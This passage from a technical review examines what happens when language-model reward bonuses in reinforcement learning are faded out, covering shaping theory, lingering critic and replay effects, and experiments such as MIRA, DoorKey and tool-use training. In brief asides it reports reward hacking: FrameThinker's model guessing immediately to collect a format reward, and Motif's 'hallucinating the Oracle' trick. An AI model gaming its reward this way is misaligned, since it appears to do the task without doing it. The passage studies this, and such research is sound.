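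MIRA adds the utility after calculating the advantage, so its critic still predicts extrinsic return. The agent also can't plan ahead to collect utility later, as it could with a reward bonus.

MIRA trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that LEARN used. The expected update is an average of terms proportional to the advantage, so the shaped update splits into two parts:

shaped update = η × (ordinary PPO update) + ξ × (utility update)

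Nourzad and Joe-Wong assume that the advantages and utilities are bounded and that PPO limits how far the policy moves at each update. Both parts of the shaped update are then finite, so it approaches the ordinary update as η goes to 1 and ξ goes to 0. Their theorem is that every stationary point of ordinary PPO (a policy at which the expected update is zero) is also, in the limit, a stationary point of MIRA.

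The theorem shows that the learning rule approaches the unshaped one, but not that the agent reaches an optimal policy for the task, because PPO also has bad stationary points. For example, when the reward is sparse, a policy that never reaches the goal gets an update of zero. Under the theorem, fading out the bonus preserves this stationary point as well as the good ones.

An agent can also get stuck when it is earning some reward. Suppose it can turn left for a reward of 0.5, or turn right and make nine more correct moves for a reward of 1. A bonus has taught it to turn left, and it knows none of the moves on the right. Once the bonus is gone, turning left still earns 0.5 and turning right almost always earns nothing, so ordinary PPO keeps reinforcing the left turn. If the bonus had taught the route on the right instead, the agent would have kept that route and earned twice as much, even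 though the theorem applies equally to both runs.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a training run of limited length gets close to any stationary point. An agent that has almost stopped trying alternatives may take a very long time to change its behavior.

### Where MIRA's agents ended up

Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested whether MIRA preserves PPO's final performance on FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without sliding into holes. The ice is slippery, but the language model planned routes as if it weren't, so its advice was slightly wrong. Plain PPO and two versions of MIRA still ended with similar returns, averaged over four runs each. The version that received suggestions before training learned fastest at the start.

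They chose FrozenLake because PPO reliably finds the optimal policy there. The result therefore shows that slightly wrong advice did no lasting damage on a task that the agent could have learned alone. It can't show what happens on tasks where PPO gets stuck, such as the DoorKey grid world:

| Method | Final return on DoorKey |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0.009 |
| MIRA, suggestions before training only | 0.295 |
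| MIRA, plus 10 queries during training | 0.902 |
| MIRA, plus 20 queries during training | 0.910 |

All four agents' updates approached PPO's, but some agents did far better than PPO's result of about 0.009 because early guidance had taken them to a region where PPO could learn. Misleading guidance could have a lasting effect in the same way.

Another experiment tested whether the choice of language model matters. It trained agents in a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, and the agents differed only in which of several 2025 language models guided them from the start. Their final returns differed, and GPT-o4-mini led to the highest. Gemma 3 led to poor results because it advised the agent to check the door after picking up any object, which wasted steps. The agent guided by Claude Sonnet 4 improved early, then stalled, but eventually recovered.

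In a further test, all the agents used GPT-o4-mini until the final phase of training, when Gemini Pro replaced it and the system stopped screening the suggestions. Nourzad and Joe-Wong also tested both models on a situation where the agent had searched everywhere and could see no key. GPT-o4-mini correctly inferred that the agent already had the key, but Gemini Pro didn't and discouraged an action it shouldn't have. Learning slowed after the change and the final return was slightly lower, but performance didn't collapse.

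These differences would be strong evidence of lasting effects if ξ was close to zero by the end, but the published settings don't include final weights. They list utility weights of 0.9 for FrozenLake and between 0.15 and 0.3 for four other tasks, and nothing for the version of DoorKey with distractions. The agents may have ended differently because some guidance was still active, they had settled on different policies after it faded, or they needed more training, and the theorem is compatible with each of these explanations.

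The late change of model is even harder to interpret because MIRA applies some suggestions by directly making the discouraged actions less likely, rather than through the utility. The theorem covers only the shaped advantage, so it doesn't rule out a late effect from these suggestions even if ξ was already zero.

### Removing a bonus does not undo earlier updates

Optimistic Policy Regularization gives the agent a bonus for actions from its best episodes. Pham and colleagues, who developed it, prove that once the bonus's weight fades to zero, the combined return of any policy equals its extrinsic return. They add that fading the bonus does not undo earlier updates or recover the network that training without a bonus would have produced.

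The earlier updates matter because they changed the agent's policy, which then collected different experience. When λ reaches zero, the agent keeps its parameters and what it learned from that experience.

They tested how much damage an agent can repair by reversing the bonus, so that it favoured bad actions, and giving it a weight of 2, four times their usual setting. They ran this on 120 small problems and measured progress at the task:

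| Bonus | Progress |
|---|---|
| None | 0.995 |
| Fades over 40 updates | 0.990 |
| Fades over 100 updates | 0.932 |
| Constant | −0.805 |

Fading repaired nearly all of the damage here, and the slower fade left the agent further behind. But recovery was easier in this test because the updates were calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples, so an agent couldn't overlook a good action just because it had never tried it.

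With one run per game on the ten Atari games, the median score was 156.6 percent of human performance with fading and 154.9 percent without it. That gap is far smaller than the differences between random seeds, so we can't tell from it whether fading helped.

### How old bonuses stay in the training system

Setting λ to zero changes only the rewards the agent receives from then on. Other parts of the training system may still contain old bonuses, and until those are gone, the learning rule differs from the one used without bonuses.

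One such part is replay memory, a store of past steps that many algorithms sample at random to learn from. Suppose λ falls linearly from 0.3 to zero over 4 million steps, and the memory holds the combined rewards from the last million. When λ reaches zero, the bonus still has an average weight of 0.0375 in the stored rewards, almost four times the critical weight in the blue room at a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent has visited the room at a steady rate, the average takes nearly 500,000 more steps to fall below the critical weight.

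To avoid this, the designer can store the extrinsic reward and the bonus separately, and multiply the bonus by the current λ each time the algorithm samples a step. Algorithms such as PPO, which discard their data after each update, don't have this problem.

Recalculating stored bonuses, for example after retraining the model that produces them, requires more care. For a potential-based bonus, Bahrpeyma warns against refreshing the new state's score without also refreshing the old state's. The scores would then no longer cancel out along the agent's path, so the proof that the best policy is unchanged would no longer apply. Refreshing both scores together avoids the mismatch, but the agent's learning problem still changes slightly with each new version of the scores.

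The critic can also preserve an old bonus. Suppose λ is 0.3 in the blue room, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent has learned to stay. The critic correctly predicts a combined return of 3 for the room. The designer then switches the bonus off. A common estimate of an action's advantage is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

- For staying, this is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3.
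- For leaving, the next state has a value of 0.9, so it is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 3 = −2.19.

Staying in the room still looks better than leaving, although it no longer earns anything, because the critic's estimate of the room's value is 3. This continues until the estimate falls below 0.9. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards its new target, that takes about 120 updates while the agent remains in the room. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate starts at 30 and the same process takes about 3,400 updates.

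A gradual fade reduces this problem because the critic can adjust along the way. Estimates that use rewards from many steps also help because they depend less on the critic. Training separate critics for the extrinsic reward and the bonus keeps the problem out of the task's value estimates, as the two tables in PIES do. Once λ is zero, the agent can ignore the bonus critic.

Normalisation can preserve the bonus's effect on the scale of the rewards after the bonus has ended. Some training programs divide each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. Suppose the actual standard deviation is 3 while the bonus is active and 0.1 afterwards. If the estimate gives equal weight to the whole run, it is still about 2.1 when the bonus has been off for as long as it was on. The program then shrinks a goal reward of 1 to about 0.47, whereas an estimate based only on returns since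 the bonus ended would turn it into 10.

Dividing the task reward by outdated statistics doesn't change which policy earns the most, but many programs also give the agent an entropy bonus, an incentive to keep its actions random, which they don't divide. The task reward is then about 21 times weaker relative to the entropy bonus than it would be with up-to-date statistics, so the agent may continue to act too randomly. Resetting the statistics when the fade ends avoids this. Normalising the advantages in each batch also largely avoids it, because any constant scale cancels out.

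Training may also end before the weight is small enough. Suppose a designer plans a linear fade from 0.3 over 10 million steps but stops after 8 million, because the budget has run out or the agent's score has stopped rising. The weight is then still 0.06. In the blue room, this is below the critical weight at a discount factor of 0.9 but about six times the critical weight at 0.99, so at 0.99 the agent is still training on the wrong reward when it stops.

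## What behaviour remains after the bonus is gone?

A behaviour learned from a bonus usually survives if it also earns extrinsic reward. The agent drops a behaviour that reduces extrinsic reward only if it still tries the alternatives often enough to find out that they are better. Some useful behaviour also disappears, because the task reward arrives too rarely to maintain it. Direct tests with language bonuses are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from novelty bonuses, rewards for using tools, and supervised training.

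### Four possible outcomes

Setting λ to zero doesn't change the policy, so at first the agent still behaves as the bonus taught it.

Removing a reward bonus can't cause a sudden loss of performance, because the policy doesn't use the bonus to choose its actions, but removing an aid that is part of the policy itself can. *Action Shaping* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a learned correction to the actions of simulated robots during training and removed it at the end. If the correction was a linear function that the policy's output layer could reproduce exactly, the policy absorbed it during training, and removing it had almost no effect on performance on 20 tasks. If the correction came from a small nonlinear network, removing it lowered the normalised return by 0.44 to 0.78.

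As training continues without the bonus, a behaviour can go one of four ways:

- A useful skill survives. For example, a bonus teaches an agent to pick up a key, the key opens the door to the goal, and the goal reward keeps the agent picking up keys.
- A harmless habit survives because nothing penalises it. The delivery robot keeps using the front door when both doors are equally close. "Harmless" only means that the habit costs no extrinsic reward, so it includes Motif's trick of hallucinating the Oracle.
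- A harmful habit survives because the agent has stopped trying anything else, like the agent that never leaves the blue room.
- Good behaviour collapses. A robot that rang the bell to warn the resident stops ringing, since ringing now only costs time. An agent can even lose a skill that earns extrinsic reward, if successes are so rare that its policy drifts between them.

### How long does a neglected action take to recover?

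A simple calculation (original, not a published result) shows why harmful habits can last so long. Suppose the agent chooses once between a right and a wrong action. It has a softmax policy with a single parameter u, and it picks the right action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Training follows the exact gradient, so u moves continuously in the direction that raises the expected reward, at a speed equal to the slope, without any sampling noise. If the right action earns g more than the wrong one, then

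dp/dt = g × p² × (1 − p)²

A small p slows learning in two ways. The slope of the expected reward with respect to u is g × p(1 − p), which is small when p is small, so u changes slowly. Each change in u then changes p by only p(1 − p) times as much.

Suppose that the bonus makes the wrong action better by a gap D for a time T, and that p starts at one half. Solving the equation gives the value of p when the bonus ends:

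1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) = DT

When DT is large, the first term dominates, so p is about 1/(DT). Once the bonus is gone, the right action is better by its true gap d, so the left-hand side shrinks from DT at a rate of d per unit of time. It reaches zero when p is back at one half, so recovery to that point takes DT/d units of time.

For example, suppose the right action earns 0.1 more from the task (d = 0.1), but the bonus adds 0.6 to the wrong one, so D is 0.5. After 200 time units, DT is 100 and p has fallen to about 0.011. Recovery takes 100/0.1 = 1,000 time units, five times as long as the bonus lasted. In general, recovery takes D/d times as long as the bonus lasted, so a strong bonus does the most lasting damage when the right action earns only slightly more from the task.

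| Probability of the right action when the bonus ends | Time to return to one half |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13/d |
| 0.01 | 108/d |
| 0.001 | 1,013/d |
| 0.0001 | 10,017/d |

Most of this time passes before there is much to see. Starting from 0.01, the agent needs almost half of the total just to reach 0.02, so a designer who watches only the agent's score could easily conclude that it has stopped learning. (If each action has its own parameter, as in most softmax policies, the times in the table halve, but recovery from a given bonus still takes DT/d.)

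The shape of the schedule doesn't affect where the agent ends up in this model, because the left-hand side of the equation depends only on the total gap over time. Suppose the task prefers the right action by 0.1, the bonus adds λ to the wrong one, and the run lasts 1,000 time units. One schedule fades λ linearly from 0.4 to zero over the first 500 units. Another holds it at 0.4 for 250 units and then drops it to zero. Both bring p back to exactly one half at the end of the run. Before that, p falls as low as 0.020 with the linear fade and 0.015 with the sudden drop.

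Real agents learn from samples, which makes recovery less reliable. If an agent picks the right action with probability p = 0.0001, it has a 37 percent chance of never trying that action in 10,000 attempts. With GRPO, groups of eight and p = 0.01, 92 percent of groups contain no right action. If every wrong action earns the same reward, those groups provide no learning signal. Meanwhile, random errors in the estimated advantages can push p lower.

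The gap d may also be zero or negative. In the earlier example of the left and right turns, the better route is worth less than the other until the agent has learned every move along it, so the model predicts no recovery.

An entropy bonus, the incentive to act randomly, helps in two ways. First, with weight τ, it adds τ × ln((1 − p)/p) to the right action's advantage over the wrong one, which is 4.6τ when p is 0.01 and 9.2τ when p is 0.0001. The training program calculates this from the policy's probabilities, so it works even if the agent never samples the action. Second, the entropy bonus limits how far p can fall while the language bonus is active. With D = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, p never drops below 0.0067, however long the language bonus lasts.

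The entropy bonus also keeps the policy partly random. With a true gap of 0.1 and τ still at 0.1, the agent ends up choosing the right action only 73 percent of the time, so the designer has to fade the entropy bonus as well, preferably after the language bonus.

### A skill that collapsed in Montezuma's Revenge

The clearest test of what happens when a bonus fades uses a novelty bonus instead of a language-based one. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with PPO and Random Network Distillation, which gives a larger bonus for screens unlike those the agent has seen before. They compared three treatments, with 20 runs each:

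- A constant bonus kept a weight of 1 throughout.
- An annealed bonus started at a weight of 1 and lost 1/15,000 per training iteration, so it reached zero exactly halfway through. They adapted this from PIES, but faded the bonus inside the reward instead of keeping a separate table.
- A corrected bonus, called ADOPES, stayed on throughout, with a gradually strengthening adjustment meant to stop it from changing which actions are best for the task.

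The agents trained with an annealed bonus did well at first. Their performance fell rapidly as the bonus weight approached zero, and it did not recover in the remaining half of the run.

| Comparison | Better treatment | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Annealed and constant | Constant | 0.059 |
| Corrected and constant | Corrected | 0.038 |
| Corrected and annealed | Corrected | 0.0000024 |

The corrected bonus's advantage over the annealed one is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over the constant bonus is much less certain, since Forbes and colleagues made many comparisons and a p-value of 0.038 could easily arise by chance among them. The annealed agents did worse than those with the constant bonus, but the difference narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. There is no sign that training on task reward alone for half the run helped the annealed agents, although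 this is the phase in which fading out a bonus is supposed to help.

The annealed agents' early lead is not evidence for fading either. Forbes and colleagues took the starting weight of 1 from the paper that introduced the novelty bonus, which hadn't tested other values. They suggest that 1 was too high and that the annealed agents passed through better weights on the way to zero. When they tested a version of the corrected bonus with a starting weight of 0.5, the agents trained with it learned faster than all the others. A designer who sees an improvement early in a fade should therefore try a lower constant weight before attributing the improvement to the schedule.

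Forbes and colleagues also tried two ways of making the novelty bonus potential-based, both of which preserve the best policy in theory. Two versions of the first, with 10 runs each, did worse than the constant bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). Two versions of the second, with one run each, never earned any extrinsic reward.

The experiment doesn't show why the annealed agents got worse. The game's rewards are far apart, so once the bonus was gone, the agents may have had too little feedback to keep long sequences of moves intact, and too little exploration to find them again. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed. Forbes and colleagues divided the game's score by 1,000 instead of clipping each reward to 1 as is usual, so 100 points counted as 0.1 instead of 1. They tested only one rate of decay, so a slower fade or a small permanent weight might have avoided the collapse. (Replacing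 MIRA's language model late in training slowed learning without a collapse, but there the guidance changed rather than disappeared.)

The task's reward applied throughout the second half, so training on the wrong objective did not cause the collapse. A policy saved before the fade ended would have performed better than the final one.

### Pretraining on language rewards

Instead of fading out a language reward, a designer can use it only in a separate first phase of training. Du and colleagues did this with suggested goals in Crafter. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) did it with a simulated robot arm in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*. They had found that scores from models that compare images with text were too noisy to define a task. Even during an expert's successful attempt, the scores jumped around instead of rising steadily.

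In each pretraining episode, the arm faced random objects and received a random instruction, such as "pick up the mug". ChatGPT had written the instructions in many wordings. A model trained on video of people's daily activities scored how well the change since the start of the episode matched the instruction. The arm's reward was 0.1 times this score plus 0.9 times a novelty bonus, with no task reward. Adeniji and colleagues then trained the arm on a task reward alone, with one fixed instruction that roughly described the task.

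The pretrained agent consistently learned faster than one trained from scratch. With three runs per method, it outperformed an agent pretrained on the novelty bonus alone on some tasks and roughly matched it on others. The novelty bonus therefore accounts for much of the benefit, and the language reward for a smaller and less consistent part.

The content of the instructions mattered much more with a novelty bonus than without one. Adeniji and colleagues replaced the instructions for picking up a cup with snippets of Shakespeare. The arm learned about as well as with sensible instructions when there was no novelty bonus, but much worse when there was one. They suggest that the novelty bonus makes the arm explore widely, so it needs relevant language to direct it towards useful objects. The evidence for that explanation is weak because it comes from a single task with few runs.

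It is also unclear what the arm kept after the switch. The network that processes images and the one that predicts what will happen next both carry over from pretraining. The arm may have kept useful movements, or it may only have learned what objects look like and how they move. The task reward was also frequent and calculated from the exact positions of objects, so bad habits were much easier to correct than they would be with a reward given only on success.

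### Rewarding tool use first and answers later

Since 2025, several groups have used the same two-phase plan to teach language models to use tools. The first phase rewards a behaviour, as a process reward does, but simple rules calculate the reward, so it isn't strictly a language-based bonus.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model on 350 questions, giving it 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for using the correct format, whether or not its answer was right. The second phase used about 8,000 questions. It dropped the search reward, added a reward for the answer, and replaced the format reward with a penalty of 2 for format mistakes. The resulting model beat earlier search systems on several question sets. But those systems differ from it in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much the first phase contributed.

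*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence with a two-phase method called DeSA. In the first phase, the model earns a reward if its searches retrieve text containing the correct answer, and in the second, only for giving that answer. After both phases, a model with 3 billion parameters had a 6.96 percent rate of search flaws, such as repeating a query or not searching at all, compared with 23.36 percent for a model trained only on answers. The DeSA model also retrieved the right text more often (64.5 percent compared with 59.5) and gave more correct answers. DeSA also did better than training on both rewards at once.

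Good searching probably persisted because it still helped the model answer correctly. For the model trained with only the answer reward, attempts with clean searches ended in a correct answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for attempts with flawed searches. Some of that gap may exist because difficult questions cause both flawed searches and wrong answers, but if better searching causes even part of it, the answer reward reinforces the skill the model learned from the search reward.

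Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what happens when the bonus is removed, in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, ToolsRL, trains a vision-language model to zoom in on, rotate, flip and draw on images. For the first 200 steps, the model earned rewards only for using the tools accurately and for following the right format. For the next 200 steps, a reward for its answers replaced the tool reward. The model typically used its tools more often as this second phase went on, although it was no longer rewarded for using them. The table gives its scores on three of the tests.

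| Training | Rotated documents | Details in large images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 28.4 | 66.2 |
| Answer reward only | 62.6 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Both rewards together | 58.1 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
| Tool reward, then answer reward | 77.3 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

The two-phase plan helped most where a tool was most useful, as with upside-down pages, which a model can hardly read without turning them. It made no difference on tables. When the model received both rewards together, it often ignored the tools and reasoned in text alone. The two-phase model trained for 400 steps in total, so if the others trained for only 200, part of its lead comes from the extra training.

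A direct test would take one partly trained model, continue training one copy with the bonus and another without it, and compare their behaviour. Such tests are rare for rewards on format, style or reasoning. Researchers usually train a new model that never receives the reward, which shows whether the reward was useful but not whether a model that has already learned the behaviour would keep it after the reward stops. In *TPRU* (2026), which trains models to understand sequences of images, training without the format reward lowered performance slightly. In *SSRL* (2025), which trains models to search their own knowledge, training without the format reward made responses drastically longer and performance worse.

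In *FrameThinker* (2025), a format reward taught the model a harmful habit. The model can request extra frames from a video before answering a question, but a badly formatted request earns nothing. When the format reward was about as large as the reward for a correct answer, the model learned to answer immediately, even with a random guess, because this reliably earned the format reward. *FrameThinker* fixed this by training without the format reward from the start, so we don't know whether a model with this habit would start requesting frames again after the reward was removed.

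### Which habits does the task reward keep?

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied which learned habits survive reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. The habits came from supervised training instead of a bonus, but the same question applies when a bonus is removed. They taught three copies of a model to zoom in on images and run code. One copy learned from examples with one tool call, another from examples with two or three, and the third from examples with at least four. Each copy then had 32 GRPO updates with the correct-answer reward.

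| Tool calls per example | Answers using tools, before and after (%) | Accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7, then 75.0 | 59.3, then 67.7 |
| Two or three | 58.5, then 20.8 | 47.4, then 67.7 |
| Four or more | 50.6, then 5.4 | 43.5, then 66.2 |

The three copies reached similar final accuracy but behaved completely differently, so a good final score is very weak evidence about which behaviours remain from earlier training.

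Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of training. If I is the fraction of answers that use tools, then

dI/dt = I × (1 − I) × (success rate with tools − success rate without tools)

Tool use grows if answers with tools succeed more often than answers without them, shrinks if they succeed less often, and stays the same if there is no difference. The results fit this pattern. Before reinforcement learning, access to tools lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on the longest examples by 20 points, and that copy later almost stopped using them. For the copy trained on single calls, access to tools made almost no difference to accuracy before or after reinforcement learning. It still used them in three-quarters of its answers at the end, a habit that was harmless apart from the resources needed to run the tools.

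The harmful habit disappeared within 32 updates because the model had never stopped trying to answer without tools. It did so about half the time at the start, which gave it many chances to learn that this worked better. But in the 5 percent of answers where the model still used tools, it made 6.3 calls on average, slightly more than before.

This equation has one factor of I(1 − I), where the softmax calculation has two of p(1 − p), so learning is much faster. With a constant gap d, an action recovers from a probability of 0.01 to one half in 4.6/d instead of 108/d. But a misleading bonus also lowers the right action's probability faster, to about e^(−DT) instead of 1/(DT). When DT is 100, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With exact gradients, both learning rules still recover in the same time, DT/d. But an agent that learns from samples would never try such an unlikely action again, so the faster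 rule is more dangerous for a real agent under a long, misleading bonus.

### A style that spread through training data

A habit can also outlast its reward by getting into the data for later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with a reward for style. The reward for the playful tone of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing these words than to other answers to the same problem.

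The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised training, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in that data, along with raccoons, trolls and pigeons.

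OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the words appeared in its output even more often than in GPT-5.4's, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool.

This is an account of an incident, not a controlled test, so it can't separate the effect of the old data from that of rewards still active early in GPT-5.5's training. But it shows that setting a bonus's weight to zero is not enough to remove the behaviour it rewarded if the system reuses what the agent produced under the bonus. A designer who trains a new model on the agent's best attempts should filter out habits that only the bonus rewarded.

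### Can earlier rewards affect how fast an agent learns later?

Besides changing which actions the agent tries, the bonus may affect how readily the network learns anything new, called its plasticity. Neural networks can lose plasticity when they train for a long time on changing targets, and a fading bonus is a mild case of a changing target. A network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it can also end up worse on new examples than one trained on all of it from scratch.

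Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested whether earlier rewards have such an effect, using pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Both copies played a game that involved choosing A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 64 updates, Schulz reset everything except the weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game with different symbols.

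The copies whose rewards had depended on their choices learned the new game faster in all eight pairs, gaining 4.02 percentage points more expected reward on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16). Practice could explain part of this advantage, since these copies had spent most of the first game repeating one sequence. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore trained both copies on identical choices with the same number of rewards, and varied only whether the rewards followed one particular sequence. The copies whose rewards followed the sequence again learned faster.

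Unrelated rewards did little harm. In the first experiment, copies that had learned without rewards were about as slow on the new game as those that had learned with unrelated rewards, so the gap between meaningful and unrelated rewards is mostly due to meaningful rewards helping. If this carries over to language bonuses, a bonus that is mostly noise would fail to help the agent but wouldn't do it serious harm. That is a big extrapolation from a tiny game and a small model, and Schulz didn't test a bonus that fades or one that consistently rewards the wrong behaviour.

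Ordinary evaluation would have missed the effect. For two of the four sequences that the new game could reward, the copies with meaningful rewards scored lower than their counterparts at first but still learned faster. An agent's score when its bonus ends may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will learn from the task reward alone.

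## Can a bonus be kept without changing the best policy?

Some bonuses can be kept because they add the same total to every policy's return, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Designers can also correct an ordinary bonus, either by subtracting it later or by adjusting it whenever it would make a worse action look better. These methods remove the need to fade out the bonus, but they don't guarantee faster learning.

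### Why potential-based shaping is safe

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives λ times

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a much higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with a lower potential. LEARN's bonus has this form. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potentials are.

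To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later state's potential cancels in the same way, so after T steps the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀) on every path. The agent can't choose its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

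A raw bonus of 1 per step in the blue room made staying there forever the best policy when the weight was above 0.09. The designer could instead give the room a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step inside the room would then earn λ(0.9 − 1) = −0.1λ, and the step out would earn −λ.

| Behaviour | Bonus on each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
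| Leave at once | −λ, then 0 | −λ |
| Wait two steps, then leave | −0.1λ, −0.1λ, −λ, then 0 | −λ |
| Stay forever | −0.1λ on every step | −λ |

Leaving at once is now worth 0.81 − λ, and waiting one step first is worth 0.729 − λ. The difference is 0.081 for every weight λ.

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but the proof fails without it. If the bonus were simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s), entering the room would add λ to the reward and leaving on the next step would subtract λ, which discounting reduces to 0.9λ. The agent would gain 0.1λ each time it walked in and out. Wang and colleagues note that the reward functions their language model wrote don't enforce this correction and sometimes include penalties for making no progress, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

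According to Bahrpeyma, the 1999 proof also has a partial converse. Among bonuses that depend only on the current step, just the potential-based ones are safe in every environment. Other safe bonuses need more information, such as the agent's history or estimates of its future returns.

### What happens when an episode ends

If an episode ends after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains and depends on where and when the agent finished. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential of every terminal state to zero.

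Suppose a blue door one move from the start ends the episode without any task reward. The instruction mentions the door, so a language model gives it a potential of 1 and everything else 0. With a bonus weight of λ, going through the door earns 0.9λ, while reaching the goal is worth 0.81. When λ is above 0.9, the best policy is to go through the door. If the designer sets the door's potential to zero, going through it earns nothing, and reaching the goal is best at every weight.

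A learned potential won't reliably be zero in terminal states, so Bahrpeyma advises designers to set it to zero there explicitly. Reaching a time limit that is part of the task also counts as termination.

### What annealing does to the guarantee

A designer may still want to fade a potential-based bonus, for example because the potentials are poor and slow the agent down. A careless fade breaks the guarantee. Suppose the program multiplies the whole bonus by a weight λ_t that changes on each step. The agent then gains γλ₀Φ(s₁) on arriving in s₁ but loses γλ₁Φ(s₁) on leaving it. In an endless task, the total becomes

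−λ₀Φ(s₀) + γ(λ₀ − λ₁)Φ(s₁) + γ²(λ₁ − λ₂)Φ(s₂) + …

The terms after the first depend on the agent's path. Together they act like a raw bonus for being in states with a high potential, weighted by the drop in λ from one step to the next.

The residue is tiny when the fade is slow. If λ falls linearly from 0.3 to zero over 10 million steps, it drops by 0.00000003 per step, far below the room's critical weight. A sudden drop has a larger effect. Suppose the agent is in the room one step before λ drops from 0.3 to zero:

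- Leaving now is worth 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51.
- Waiting one step costs 0.03, after which leaving is free, so the total is 0.729 − 0.03 = 0.699.

Waiting is therefore better, but this is a minor problem because it affects only the episode in progress and most agents can't observe the schedule.

A weight that depends on the agent's location is more dangerous, because the agent can collect the residue repeatedly. If λ is 0.3 when the agent enters the room and 0.1 when it leaves, the agent gains 0.27 on the way in and loses a discounted 0.09 on the way out, for a net gain of 0.18 per loop.

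One solution is to put the weight inside the potential:

γλ_{t+1}Φ(s_{t+1}) − λ_tΦ(s_t)

The bonus then adds and subtracts the same amount for each state, so the total is −λ₀Φ(s₀) again. In the example of the sudden drop, waiting one step is now worth 0.429, less than the 0.51 for leaving at once. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can change over time in this way without changing the optimal policies. The other solution is to change λ only between episodes. If terminal potentials are zero, each episode's total is then −λΦ(s₀), using that episode's λ.

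The 2012 theorem also allows the potentials to improve during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this. But Bahrpeyma warns that the theorem treats everything the potential depends on as part of the state. If the potential depends on the learner's parameters, the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. A weight that follows the agent's success rate is therefore safest if it changes only between episodes.

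### Potentials from language models

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to split a task into subgoals and to estimate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this estimate times a constant. They prove that the optimal policies stay the same no matter how wrong the estimates are.

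They also checked the result on a three-state problem, where the agent can move forward twice to earn a reward of 1 or return to the start for a penalty of 0.1. Moving forward twice was best under all four sets of potentials they tried, including some with values up to 20 times the reward.

However, their proof assumes an endless task, and this problem ends. One of their sets gives every state a potential of 1, including the last, which adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return for finishing. This doesn't change the best policy here, because finishing was already best. But if the final potential were −3, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 2.43 = −1.53 and staying at the start forever would be worth −1, ignoring the starting potential that every policy loses. The best policy would therefore change.

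Their formula can also change the best policy when the subgoal changes, because it scores both states in a step under the old subgoal. Suppose the agent picks up a key, which raises its score on that subgoal to 1, and the next subgoal is to open a door. The agent gains γ times the constant for the key. The next step subtracts nothing, because the agent's score on the door subgoal starts at 0. The agent therefore keeps a one-time bonus for the key, which can make a detour to get it worthwhile.

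Scoring the arrival under the new subgoal restores the guarantee but penalises the agent for completing a subgoal, because its score falls from 1 to 0. A potential that adds the number of completed subgoals to the progress on the current one keeps the guarantee without this penalty.

Hounwanou and colleagues didn't test whether the potentials help an agent learn. They trained agents on DoorKey-6×6 with the shaping switched off, because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agents that received only the language model's subgoals succeeded 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for plain PPO. That difference means little because each method had only three runs, and training lasted only 30,000 steps on a task that usually needs about 500,000.

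In the runs, the program never registered a subgoal as complete, because it looked for phrases like "pick up X" while the language model wrote instructions like "Turn left to face east again".

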